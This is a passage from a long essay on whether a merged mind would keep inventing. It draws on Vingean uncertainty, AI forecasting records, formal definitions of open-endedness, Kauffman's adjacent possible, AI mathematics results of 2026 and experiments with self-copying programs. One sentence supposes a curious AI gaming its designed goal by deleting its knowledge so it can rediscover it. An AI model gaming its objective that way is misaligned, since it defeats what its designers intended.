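Later writers turned this into a principle about chess. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Yampolskiy gives a similar but general proof. A person who could predict all the decisions of a mind smarter than any human would have to be as smart as that mind, which is a contradiction. The proof only rules out predicting every decision. Even a weak player can foresee that a strong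 one will take an undefended queen. The article *Vingean uncertainty* adds that the principle can fail in very simple, closed games. In noughts and crosses, for example, people already know the best moves, so a more intelligent player could not surprise them.

But Deep Blue's programmers did know that it would try to win. As a chess player gets stronger, we become less sure of its moves and more sure of the result. *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show how this differs from predicting a random process. Suppose a spectator can't tell which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will make, so she gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using her percentages. She is equally unsure of both players' next moves, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue probably has a strength she missed, while one by RandomBlue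 is probably a blunder.

So an outcome can be predictable even when the steps leading to it are not. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay saw nothing mysterious in this and gave the example of a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for as long as the thermostat works, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat switches the heating on and off as needed to maintain it.

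One of Deutsch's examples of this pattern, from *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of his book, is the traditional story of a prisoner who escapes execution by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner can't yet know what new idea might save him. He may learn a conjuring trick, find a way out of the prison or think of something that pleases the king more than a talking horse. All of these ideas would serve the same purpose of keeping him alive.

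The other example is President Kennedy's 1962 speech about going to the Moon, in which he said the rocket would need metal alloys that nobody had yet invented. Deutsch uses the speech to show that people can reasonably expect a project to succeed without being able to calculate its chances. It also shows that people can know what an invention is for before they know what it is. The goal of reaching the Moon was set before engineers discovered the alloys, and the discovery didn't change it.

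A merged mind could also know what it would use its inventions for without knowing what they would be. If its goal was the survival of everyone who joined, new physics might give it better ways to keep them alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in a reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. Bostrom expected that we would create the minds that govern the future, or perhaps be those minds ourselves, so we should be able to influence their values. Their technology would then let them arrange the world to suit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when such minds first appear, and predict that the world will settle into whatever arrangement best serves one of those values. Such a world could still produce endless surprising inventions, and it is very close to the future that people who worry about merger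 have in mind.

Bostrom's forecast assumes that the mind is powerful enough to get what it wants and that it will keep wanting the same thing. The second assumption is safe in chess, because the rules fix what counts as winning. But Deutsch's list of the knowledge that could change the future includes "moral knowledge, political knowledge, aesthetic knowledge". If a mind's discoveries could change its view of what is worth wanting, knowing its present goals would not be enough to predict the outcome.

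Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point about Deep Blue to agents that build their own successors or rewrite their own code. Such an agent can't know exactly what the improved version will do, so it has to approve the new design on more general grounds, such as evidence that the new version will pursue the same goals. The argument about chess doesn't establish how good that evidence could be.

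### Unpredictable to whom?

People today could not predict a merged mind's inventions, because they know less than it would and are probably less intelligent. But this is only weak evidence that the mind's future is open, since a novice can't predict how a grandmaster will force checkmate even when the checkmate is already certain.

The mind itself could not predict the inventions either, for Popper's reason. This matters more, because the mind could not plan its whole future and would sometimes have to respond to things it had not prepared for, perhaps in ways its founders would have disliked. But it could have a general policy for surprises, such as rejecting anything that threatened its founding goal.

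An outside observer might still be able to predict the mind. If physics is deterministic, an observer with a complete copy of the mind and its surroundings and a much faster computer could run everything forward and see each invention before the mind made it. Popper wanted to rule this out in *The Open Universe: An Argument for Indeterminism*. Limits on self-prediction alone can't rule it out, because the contrary lamp is deterministic and still falsifies every card put in its slot. If physics includes real chance, the observer could not foresee every detail, but the mind's goals might survive every chance event.

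The most useful observer for the debate about merger is the one in Finnveden and colleagues' definition of lock-in, who has watched millions of similar civilisations. This observer might be unable to predict what a particular merged mind would invent next, but know that nearly all such minds had kept their original goals. By their definition, the future would then be locked in even though the inventions were unpredictable. The reply that invention keeps the future open therefore works only if some inventions would affect goals or power in ways that even this observer couldn't predict, and Popper's argument doesn't show that any would.

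### The record of AI forecasts

Progress in AI depends partly on ideas that nobody has had yet, so forecasts of it test how much people can foresee. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

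| Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI can complete tasks that take people three hours, with 80% reliability | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
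| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | An apparent solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems solved by October |

Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters put the chance of it happening that year at 5%. That miss alone would prove little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but many of the other misses were in the same direction. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well in other fields seem to fail there. This is roughly what one would expect from Popper's argument.

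Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, and others were too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one survey's median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same respondents underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, and by July a preliminary update had raised this to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

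Todd's account of his mistakes makes the record look less like support for Popper. He had not known whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would continue. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. He could do this by reading a trend correctly, without foreseeing any particular invention. Kurzweil could similarly extrapolate the price of computing without knowing which chips would keep it falling.

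Trends can mislead too. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at around 72%. About 92% of Americans now use it. A century earlier, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated a law of accelerating progress from the growth of coal output, and predicted that by 2025 the rate of progress would be "a straight line to infinity". Both men had to assume that whatever had driven the trend would continue to drive it.

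The forecasts Todd scored also leave out the inventions Popper's argument is mainly about. Each was a response to a question somebody had already thought to ask, such as when AI would reach a certain score. Nobody could have asked forecasters in 1900 to estimate the chance of the internet. The record is therefore better evidence about how soon people will reach goals they already have than about what they will discover on the way. It also covers only 18 months, while the worry about merger concerns millions of years.

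AI forecasters are the closest thing so far to a mind predicting itself. According to Alexander, they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In the latest contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Yet AI forecasters too have underestimated progress in AI. They may have learned this caution from human forecasts, or progress in AI may be hard for anyone to predict.

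Whether a merged mind would ever change its aims is a conditional question, because it asks what would happen if people merged. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying such forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes.

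## Whether invention would continue or run out

An unpredictable process can still end, so the reply from invention also depends on the merged mind continuing to invent. That mind might run out of things worth inventing or stop looking for them.

### What makes a system open-ended

Researchers in artificial life and AI call a system open-ended if it keeps producing new things. That description is too loose, because a television tuned to static never shows the same picture twice either. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a stricter definition. An observer watches a system produce a series of items, such as designs or theorems, and tries to predict later items from earlier ones. Let E(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that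 observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any t and any later item T, there is a still later item T′ with E(t, T′) > E(t, T).
- Learnability: E(t′, T) < E(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose someone has watched a merged mind for 100 years and tries to predict what it will invent in year 200. If the mind meets the novelty condition, some later year's inventions will be even harder to predict from what the observer knows now. If it meets the learnability condition, the observer would predict year 200's inventions better after watching for 150 years.

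Television static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned that every pattern of dots is equally likely, no later picture is harder to predict than any other. A television that jumped at random between unrelated channels would fail the second, because knowing the old channels would not help the observer predict the next one.

Whether invention seems to continue depends on who is watching and for how long. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could not learn from them, an engineering student would be surprised and would learn, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight would understand the designs without being surprised. An AI agent called AdA learned to handle more and more of the 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated world, but its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.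 Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" gives AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as one of its main examples of an open-ended system. People learned from its moves, but it kept finding strategies that beat them. Its goal was always to win at Go, though. A merged mind could also be open-ended in this sense after its goals were locked in.

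### A mind that watches itself

If everyone joined a single mind, nobody would be left outside it to be surprised. Hughes and colleagues allow any kind of observer, and they expect that a superhuman AI might judge itself open-ended after people could no longer follow its work. But they also require that the observer be unable to intervene in the system, and a mind that observes itself obviously can intervene.

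A mind that ran as software could partly solve this by saving a copy of itself on the day it formed. The copy would have no say in what the mind did next, but could study the first century of inventions and try to predict those of later centuries. The mind would look open-ended if the copy's predictions kept getting worse for more distant centuries but improved as it read more of the record. If the inventions eventually became too difficult for the copy to learn from, as aircraft are for a mouse, the mind would need a newer copy.

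The observer also decides which errors matter. Hughes and colleagues use this choice to represent what the observer finds interesting, and they require the observer to make it before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore what the system produced and make up its own surprises. A merged mind can't fully meet this requirement, because it knows a great deal about itself. If its interests changed, it could also judge itself open-ended in every century by a different standard each time.

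Memory is a more practical problem. Hughes and colleagues describe a person who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles until her memory is full. She then forgets what a derivative is, and can no longer follow an article on the chain rule. A merged mind of fixed size would eventually face the same problem, although it could delay it by storing what it knew more compactly.

### Newer definitions

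In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that a system can be both novel and learnable without getting better at anything. They instead measure how much information an agent needs to keep improving. For any level of reward, they calculate the smallest amount of information about the environment that would let an agent choose an action that earns that much. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward in a way that makes this amount grow in proportion to time.

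A gambler choosing between eight slot machines with unknown payouts needs only three bits of information to name the best one, so there is soon nothing useful left to learn. Even an unlimited number of machines doesn't make the problem open-ended if their payouts are unrelated, because the useful information grows only with the logarithm of the time spent playing.

Zhu and Van Roy then describe an environment that does qualify, which works like an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the payout when it is on. The amount is usually negative, but about one switch in six is worth turning on. The agent can turn on as many switches as it likes, so it can always raise the payout by finding more good ones.

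Zhu and Van Roy also show that a version in which the agent can only win or lose is still open-ended. The agent's chance of winning can never exceed 100%, but getting closer always takes more information. Similarly, a merged mind with one fixed goal, such as keeping its members alive, might always have something useful to learn about how to do that, even if it was already very good at it. But they assume an endless supply of switches, which the universe may not provide.

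*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a higher standard, strong open-endedness, which requires a system to change the rules that determine which states it can reach. A system with fixed rules may follow a great many paths, but only within the possibilities those rules already define. A mind that could rewrite its own software might meet this standard, but one that had protected its software against every change would not.

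The AI models of 2024 were not open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, because they were trained on fixed datasets. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) places many current systems, such as language models with added memory, between a fixed model and a fully open-ended agent.

### How inventions make room for others

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything one step away from what already exists "the adjacent possible". Nobody could have made a web browser in 1900, because there were no computers or computer networks. Each invention brings some others within reach, so the list of possible next inventions can grow while people work through it.

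Kauffman and several co-authors turned this idea into an equation, which *The TAP equation* (2022) gives in this form:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) × M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of items at step t, and μ is the share that disappears at each step. C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i of the items, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new. The sum covers pairs, triples and so on, up to a combination of all the items. In most uses of the equation, αᵢ shrinks as i rises. *Biocosmology* (2022) explains that this is because larger combinations are presumably harder to find and test.

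In the simplest case, new items come only from combining pairs of existing ones, and no items are lost. Suppose there are 100 items, and 1% of all possible pairs yield something new in each round.

| Round | Items at the start | Possible pairs | New items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | about 50 |
| 2 | about 150 | 11,100 | about 110 |
| 3 | about 260 | 33,800 | about 340 |
| 4 | about 600 | 179,000 | about 1,800 |
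| 5 | about 2,400 | 2.8 million | about 28,000 |

In this calculation, a pair that failed in one round can succeed in the next. If inventors can try each pair only once, the stock grows more slowly, reaching about 150, 210, 320 and 620 after the first four rounds, but it never stops growing. But with a success rate of 0.2%, the first round adds ten items, the second adds two, and the stock levels off at about 113. For a starting stock of 100, invention runs out if the success rate is below about 0.5%.

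In this version of the model, merging could restart invention. If three societies with nothing in common had each stalled at 113 items, they could pool what they had and try combinations that none could have tried alone. At the same rate of 0.2%, their joint stock would then grow without limit. A mind that had already absorbed everybody could not use this method again.

The full equation produces much faster growth than the table shows. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a continuous-time version that reaches infinity at a finite date. No physical process can do that, so something must slow the growth first. In some versions, older items lose their ability to produce new ones, which can prevent growth from reaching infinity in finite time.

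*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) claims that the equation roughly fits the history of molecules over 13.8 billion years, of species over 4 billion years and of human tools over 2.8 million years. All three grew very slowly and then very fast. The fit is weak evidence for the equation, because many other equations produce the same shape. The equation also counts a new kind of bottle opener and the discovery of electricity as one item each, so even endless growth in M wouldn't show that important inventions continue.

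### Reasons to expect an end

Nick Bostrom has argued that technology could be completed. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, he proposed in several works, including *The Future of Humanity*, that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as they don't stop trying. This leads to the idea of technological maturity, which he defines roughly as close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.

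The conjecture is a problem for the reply from invention, because continued effort is what would bring technology to completion. It is plausible wherever physics sets a ceiling. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can't turn more than half of that heat into work. Once engineers have built one that reaches 49%, they have almost no efficiency left to gain. They could still make it quieter, cheaper or more beautiful, because maturity is about what people can do, and the ways to do it may be endless.

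A mind might also be unable to tell whether it had reached technological maturity, because it could wrongly think its physics was final, as Michelson did in 1894.

Invention could also fade because each new idea takes more work to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compares the number of researchers in various fields with the progress those fields made. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

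Economists dispute what such figures mean. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists several objections, including that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, and that technologies have become less disruptive without research becoming less efficient. Other economists have criticised these explanations. Bloom and colleagues also measure progress in percentages, so doubling the power of a modern chip counts the same as doubling that of a 1971 chip, although it adds far more computing power.

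If each discovery takes more work than the last, invention could nearly stop without ever running out. Suppose a mind devotes the same effort to research every year, and its first discovery takes one year, the next two years, the next four, and so on. It would make 19 discoveries in its first million years and only ten more by the end of its first billion.

If discoveries became harder to make, a merged mind could put more effort into research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that once AI can do research as well as people can, adding computers will add researchers, which may raise output by far more than the growing difficulty of research lowers it. Economists disagree about how far this can go. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), in several of their models the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back growth, but in another, growth can still explode if automation spreads fast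 enough. In the very long run, a mind that spread through space at a constant speed would gain territory only with the cube of time, so if the resources needed for each discovery kept doubling, they would eventually exceed those within its reach.

The last reason is that a deterministic machine with fixed memory and no new input must eventually loop. With N bits of memory, it must repeat a state within 2^N steps, so a three-bit machine does so within eight.

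This limit is real but very remote. Three hundred bits allow about 10^90 states, and a machine taking a trillion trillion steps a second would need more than 10^58 years to go through them all. Yet 300 bits can store only about 37 characters of ordinary text, and nearly all 37-character strings are gibberish. So a system can run for an extremely long time without repeating itself and still produce very little of value. A merged mind would be more likely to run short of good ideas, or of memory to store them, than of new states.

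### Replies to the case for an end

A machine that can keep adding memory never has to repeat itself. Even a simple counter can reach new numbers forever if it can keep adding digits. But memory takes matter and energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, which puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. If this acceleration continues, a merged mind could put off reaching the limit for a very long time, but not forever.

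Information from outside would also break the loop. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that every physical system is finite and so cannot produce unlimited novelty by itself, which means that any unlimited novelty must come from outside the individual. For people, much of it comes from other people. A mind that included everyone would have to get it from nature, for example by doing experiments or exploring other planets. It could also feed itself random numbers, but like television static, these would keep changing without giving it anything worth learning.

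In *Time Without End* (1979), a paper on whether life could last forever, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that mathematics is inexhaustible because no finite set of axioms and rules could capture all of it. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It shows that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and could be listed by a computer, some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from it. A mathematician can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the larger set will still leave other truths unprovable. Dyson hoped that physics would turn out to be inexhaustible in the same way.

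Gödel's theorem shows that a mind could never finish mathematics by one fixed method, but not that what remained would be interesting. The standard way to extend a set of axioms is to add the statement that they are consistent, then do the same for the extended set, and so on. Each statement is new but easy to predict from the previous ones. Dyson's argument also depends on a memory that can grow, which Dyson wanted too, because a mind with limited memory could write down only a limited number of proofs.

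Equations provide better examples than consistency statements. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Whatever method a mind used, it would be unable to settle some of these equations until it thought of another method.

Invention may continue longer in art and ways of life than in technology. People judge a technology largely by what it does, so a better one can make the search for others pointless. A great novel doesn't make other novels pointless. But a mind that had read a billion detective stories might find the next one uninformative, even if nobody had written it before. New styles would have to keep appearing, and combining existing ones might not be enough. Ways of life depend partly on circumstances and on what other people are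 doing, so they can also change when technology doesn't. The worry about history is mainly about this kind of invention, and neither Gödel's theorem nor the engine's ceiling has much to do with it.

### The mathematics of late 2026

We can see in mathematics what happens when a very capable mind works quickly through unsolved problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The problems included 90 of the 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems in all.

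Many mathematicians saw this as using up their supply of open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu recalled opening the list and finding almost all the major open problems in group theory, his own field. Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) compared mathematicians to professional Go players after AlphaGo. Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, but mathematicians can't be the first to prove a theorem that has already been proved.

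The best evidence of depletion came seven weeks later. Multiplying two square grids of numbers, each with n rows, takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. Mathematicians had been finding faster methods since the late 1960s, and the October release brought the number of steps down to about n^(9/4). On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. The search for a lower exponent is over, and a merged mind could not find one any more than it could build an engine that beat the limit on efficiency. The same evening, OpenAI settled almost exactly how many operations of a standard kind it takes to compute the Fourier transform, another question from the 1960s.

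Aaronson nevertheless expected these results to open up "a whole new continent of mathematical truth" and compared the moment to Galileo first pointing a telescope at the stars. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), which he wrote the day after the October release, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She said that the proof of the conjecture introduced a completely new and bizarre code. Two days later, Aaronson added that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 sets of results could do all sorts of new things with them.

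Some of this had already begun. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs the spacing of prime numbers. One of the October papers greatly restricted where those zeros could lie, and four other papers in the release cited it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved a generalised form of the hypothesis on 20 November. The problem had been open since 1859, and the full solution came about six weeks after the first major breakthrough.

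Several of the proofs also look like Kauffman's combinations. Leech and colleagues note that the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a favourite trick of his, which he had taken from one branch of mathematics to use in another, appeared in the solutions of two problems that "could not be farther apart". This suggests that human mathematicians had left many good combinations untried, but it doesn't show how many remain.

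The cost of the results also complicates the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. Specialists had failed to solve some of these problems for decades. But the average leaves out the breakthrough on the Riemann hypothesis, which probably took far more computing. The model also failed on about nine problems out of ten, and those that remain will tend to be harder.

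Whether the stock of problems runs out depends on how fast people or machines pose new ones. Suppose each new batch of work solves 9% of the problems still open. With no new problems, more than half of the original 4,000 would be solved after eight batches. If mathematicians added 100 good problems after each batch, the stock would settle at about 1,100. The October release gives a rough figure for the rate of solving problems but none for the rate of posing new ones.

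Solving an old problem can raise new ones. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a result about the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers. In November, AI proved a conjecture from the 1970s that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, far more than the proofs show to be necessary, so mathematicians still don't know exactly how many are needed.

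Another source of invention is the rest of the world. In *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026), Auffinger, a mathematician who often talks to biologists, says that many of their questions need mathematics that doesn't exist yet. Attempts to understand how gene frequencies drift, for example, helped create a new class of random processes. This source would last only as long as the world contained something the merged mind didn't understand.

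In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguishes two views of progress in mathematics. The first is that mathematicians work through a checklist of famous problems, and the second is that mathematics is inherently unfinished and develops partly through changes in what people want from it. Nicholas Williams similarly told Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. Running out of problems is a much more serious danger on the first view, but on the second, the future of mathematics depends on someone still wanting something from it.

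It is also unclear whether people will be able to learn from the new proofs. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that humans seemed to have understood almost none of them. If that continued, the proofs would be novel to people but not learnable, so the AI would not be open-ended for them. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that abstraction has already compressed thousands of years of science into an undergraduate degree and that AI could use it to make its own findings understandable. A merged mind would also need abstraction to build on its discoveries without running out of memory. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) holds that the product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems have only ever been its residue. If he is right, a mind could still have centuries of work left to understand a theorem it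 had already proved.

### Why would a mind without rivals bother?

Competition drove much of the activity of autumn 2026, and a single mind would have no competitors. On 23 November Anthropic released its proof of the conjecture about the permanent, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish a milestone result because they had heard rumours of an AI proof.

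These cases show that rivals affect when people publish, but they reveal much less about whether anyone would have looked for the proofs without rivals. Rivalry can also slow invention. According to Windows on Theory, sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won jobs by beating each other in equation-solving duels, so they kept their best formulas secret. Auffinger has started advising his students to be careful about sharing unfinished work because he fears that someone with an AI will complete it first. Within a merged mind, there would be no reason for this secrecy.

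A single mind could also create its own competition. AlphaGo became superhuman partly by playing against itself. Another system, POET, trains agents on obstacle courses that change along with them, so that skills learned on one course can help with another. But Hughes and colleagues, who discuss both systems, expect POET to stop producing anything new once its agents can handle every terrain the simulator can make. A mind that practised against itself would need a much richer world to keep inventing.

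Need would be a more reliable motive for invention, at least for a while. A mind that wanted to keep its members alive would have to prepare for failing hardware and exploding stars, and it might always be able to lower the risk a little further. Once the risk was tiny, though, research might use more resources than the added safety was worth, or seem more dangerous than the remaining threats. The mind might then stop inventing. A civilisation that feared drift might stop much earlier.

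Curiosity doesn't depend on threats or competition. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) describes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2010 proposal that something is interesting to an observer when it improves the observer's ability to predict. Engineers could give a mind this kind of curiosity as a goal. The mind would soon lose interest in static, which it could never learn to predict better, and in anything it already understood. It would therefore have a reason to keep looking for things that were new and learnable.

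But this curiosity would weaken if discoveries became rare, which is when the mind would need it most. If the mind enjoyed learning for its own sake, it could also satisfy its curiosity in a way its designers had not intended, for example by deleting everything it knew about prime numbers and discovering them again.

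## Whether variety survives when minds are joined

The reply from invention holds only if variety survives the merger, because a merged mind could stay curious but keep making the same kind of discovery. Nobody has merged any minds, so the evidence has to come from other things that have joined or become more connected: cells, computer programs, groups of people solving puzzles, and people who all consult the same few AI models.

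### Mergers in evolution

Around two billion years ago, one simple cell took in another, and the pair began to reproduce as a unit. The smaller cell's descendants are mitochondria, which supply energy to nearly all the cells of animals, plants and fungi. Biologists call organisms with these merged cells eukaryotes.

The theoretical biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry counted this merger among eight "major evolutionary transitions". In some of the others, single cells formed animals and plants, solitary insects formed colonies with sterile workers, and primate groups became human societies with language. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, gives the three marks by which they recognised a transition:

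- Things that could once reproduce independently come together and can then reproduce only as a whole.
- The parts divide up the work and specialise.
- New ways of storing and passing on information appear, which gives natural selection something new to act on.

Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues that AI is another such transition, in which people and machines form a new partnership. He counts the growth of cities and the Industrial Revolution, which joined people to engines, as earlier steps. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, can walk into the jungle with no tools and come out three days later with food, but he thinks city dwellers could no more survive alone than one of their cells could. He expects AIs to come in many sizes and soon to outnumber people, so his transition would lead to something like linked minds rather than a single one. It doesn't yet meet the criterion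 about reproduction, because people can still have children without AI.

The history of life looks encouraging for variety. Eukaryotes diversified into everything from yeast to whales, and they did not replace bacteria, as Agüera y Arcas points out in his book. Nor did social insects replace solitary ones. Each merger added new kinds of life and left many of the old kinds in place.

But the merged cell diversified only through its descendants, which formed separate lineages in different places, and natural selection kept the lineages that coped best. A single mind that included everyone would have no separate lineages, and no other minds would remain outside it the way bacteria remained outside the merged cell.

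A closer comparison for a single mind is one animal's body. Liver cells and nerve cells do different work, although they carry nearly the same genes and normally serve the same animal. When a cell starts to multiply for its own benefit, the result is cancer, which the body tries to suppress. The cells in a body therefore do many different jobs while mostly serving the same end.

Bodies do evolve internally in one way. The immune system makes an enormous range of antibodies through partly random changes to its cells' genes, then multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind to an invader. A single mind could treat ideas the same way, generating many variants and keeping those that best served its existing goals. It could then go on producing new methods without ever testing the goals themselves.

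### Programs that learned to copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas bases part of his case on an experiment in which self-copying programs arose from random ones. The experiment, reported in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), started with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, and nearly all the rest did nothing. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result and split it in two again. Some instructions copied a byte from one place to another, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The experimenters set no goal and gave no rewards.

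Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They were rarely present from the start, since only three of 1,000 short runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds. Even a working copier that the experimenters wrote and planted took over in only 22% of short runs, because other programs could overwrite it before it spread. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. The experimenters concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. In his book, Agüera y Arcas goes further and finds all three marks of a major transition in the way these programs combined.

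Two years later, some of the same researchers, including Agüera y Arcas, reached a more modest conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a new test that recognises a self-copier when it first appears rather than after it has taken over. This let them compare the original set-up with drawing programs at random.

| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copier, on average |
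| --- | --- |
| Programs interact in pairs | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |

Interaction beat blind chance, but chance with a sensible mix of bytes beat interaction by a factor of about eleven.

Knierim and colleagues also tried blocking mergers, which they defined as copying together bytes that had not travelled together before. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they no longer took over. So in this system, combining pieces mattered less for finding a successful program than for letting it spread. The researchers still think biology gains a great deal from recombining genes, and they regard their programs as a poor model of how it does so.

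A merger of minds would make ideas spread much faster, and the original experiment suggests that fast spreading can reduce variety. When any program could meet any other, the time a copier needed to take over half the population grew with the logarithm of the population's size. The researchers also placed 32,400 programs on a grid, where each could interact only with programs at most two squares away. There, copiers spread as a wave, and takeover time grew with the length of the grid's sides. If the population were a hundred times larger, copiers in the mixed population would need only about seven more doublings to take over, but the wave on the grid would take ten times as long. The slower spread on the grid gave different copiers time to establish themselves, coexist and compete.

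Variety could also return after one program had taken over. In a version run on a grid in another programming language, one self-copying program quickly filled the whole space, but many steps later its descendants differed from one another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that no program dominated for good. This is good news for a population of linked minds that have all adopted the same idea. It is less relevant to a mind that checks every copy of itself against the original, because the descendants could diverge only if nobody corrected the changes.

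### Groups of people looking for answers

Social scientists disagree about whether a group finds better answers when its members can easily see one another's work. They often describe a problem as a landscape, where each possible answer is a place and better answers are higher. On a smooth landscape, anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the top. A rugged landscape has many peaks, and someone who climbs the nearest may get stuck far below the highest.

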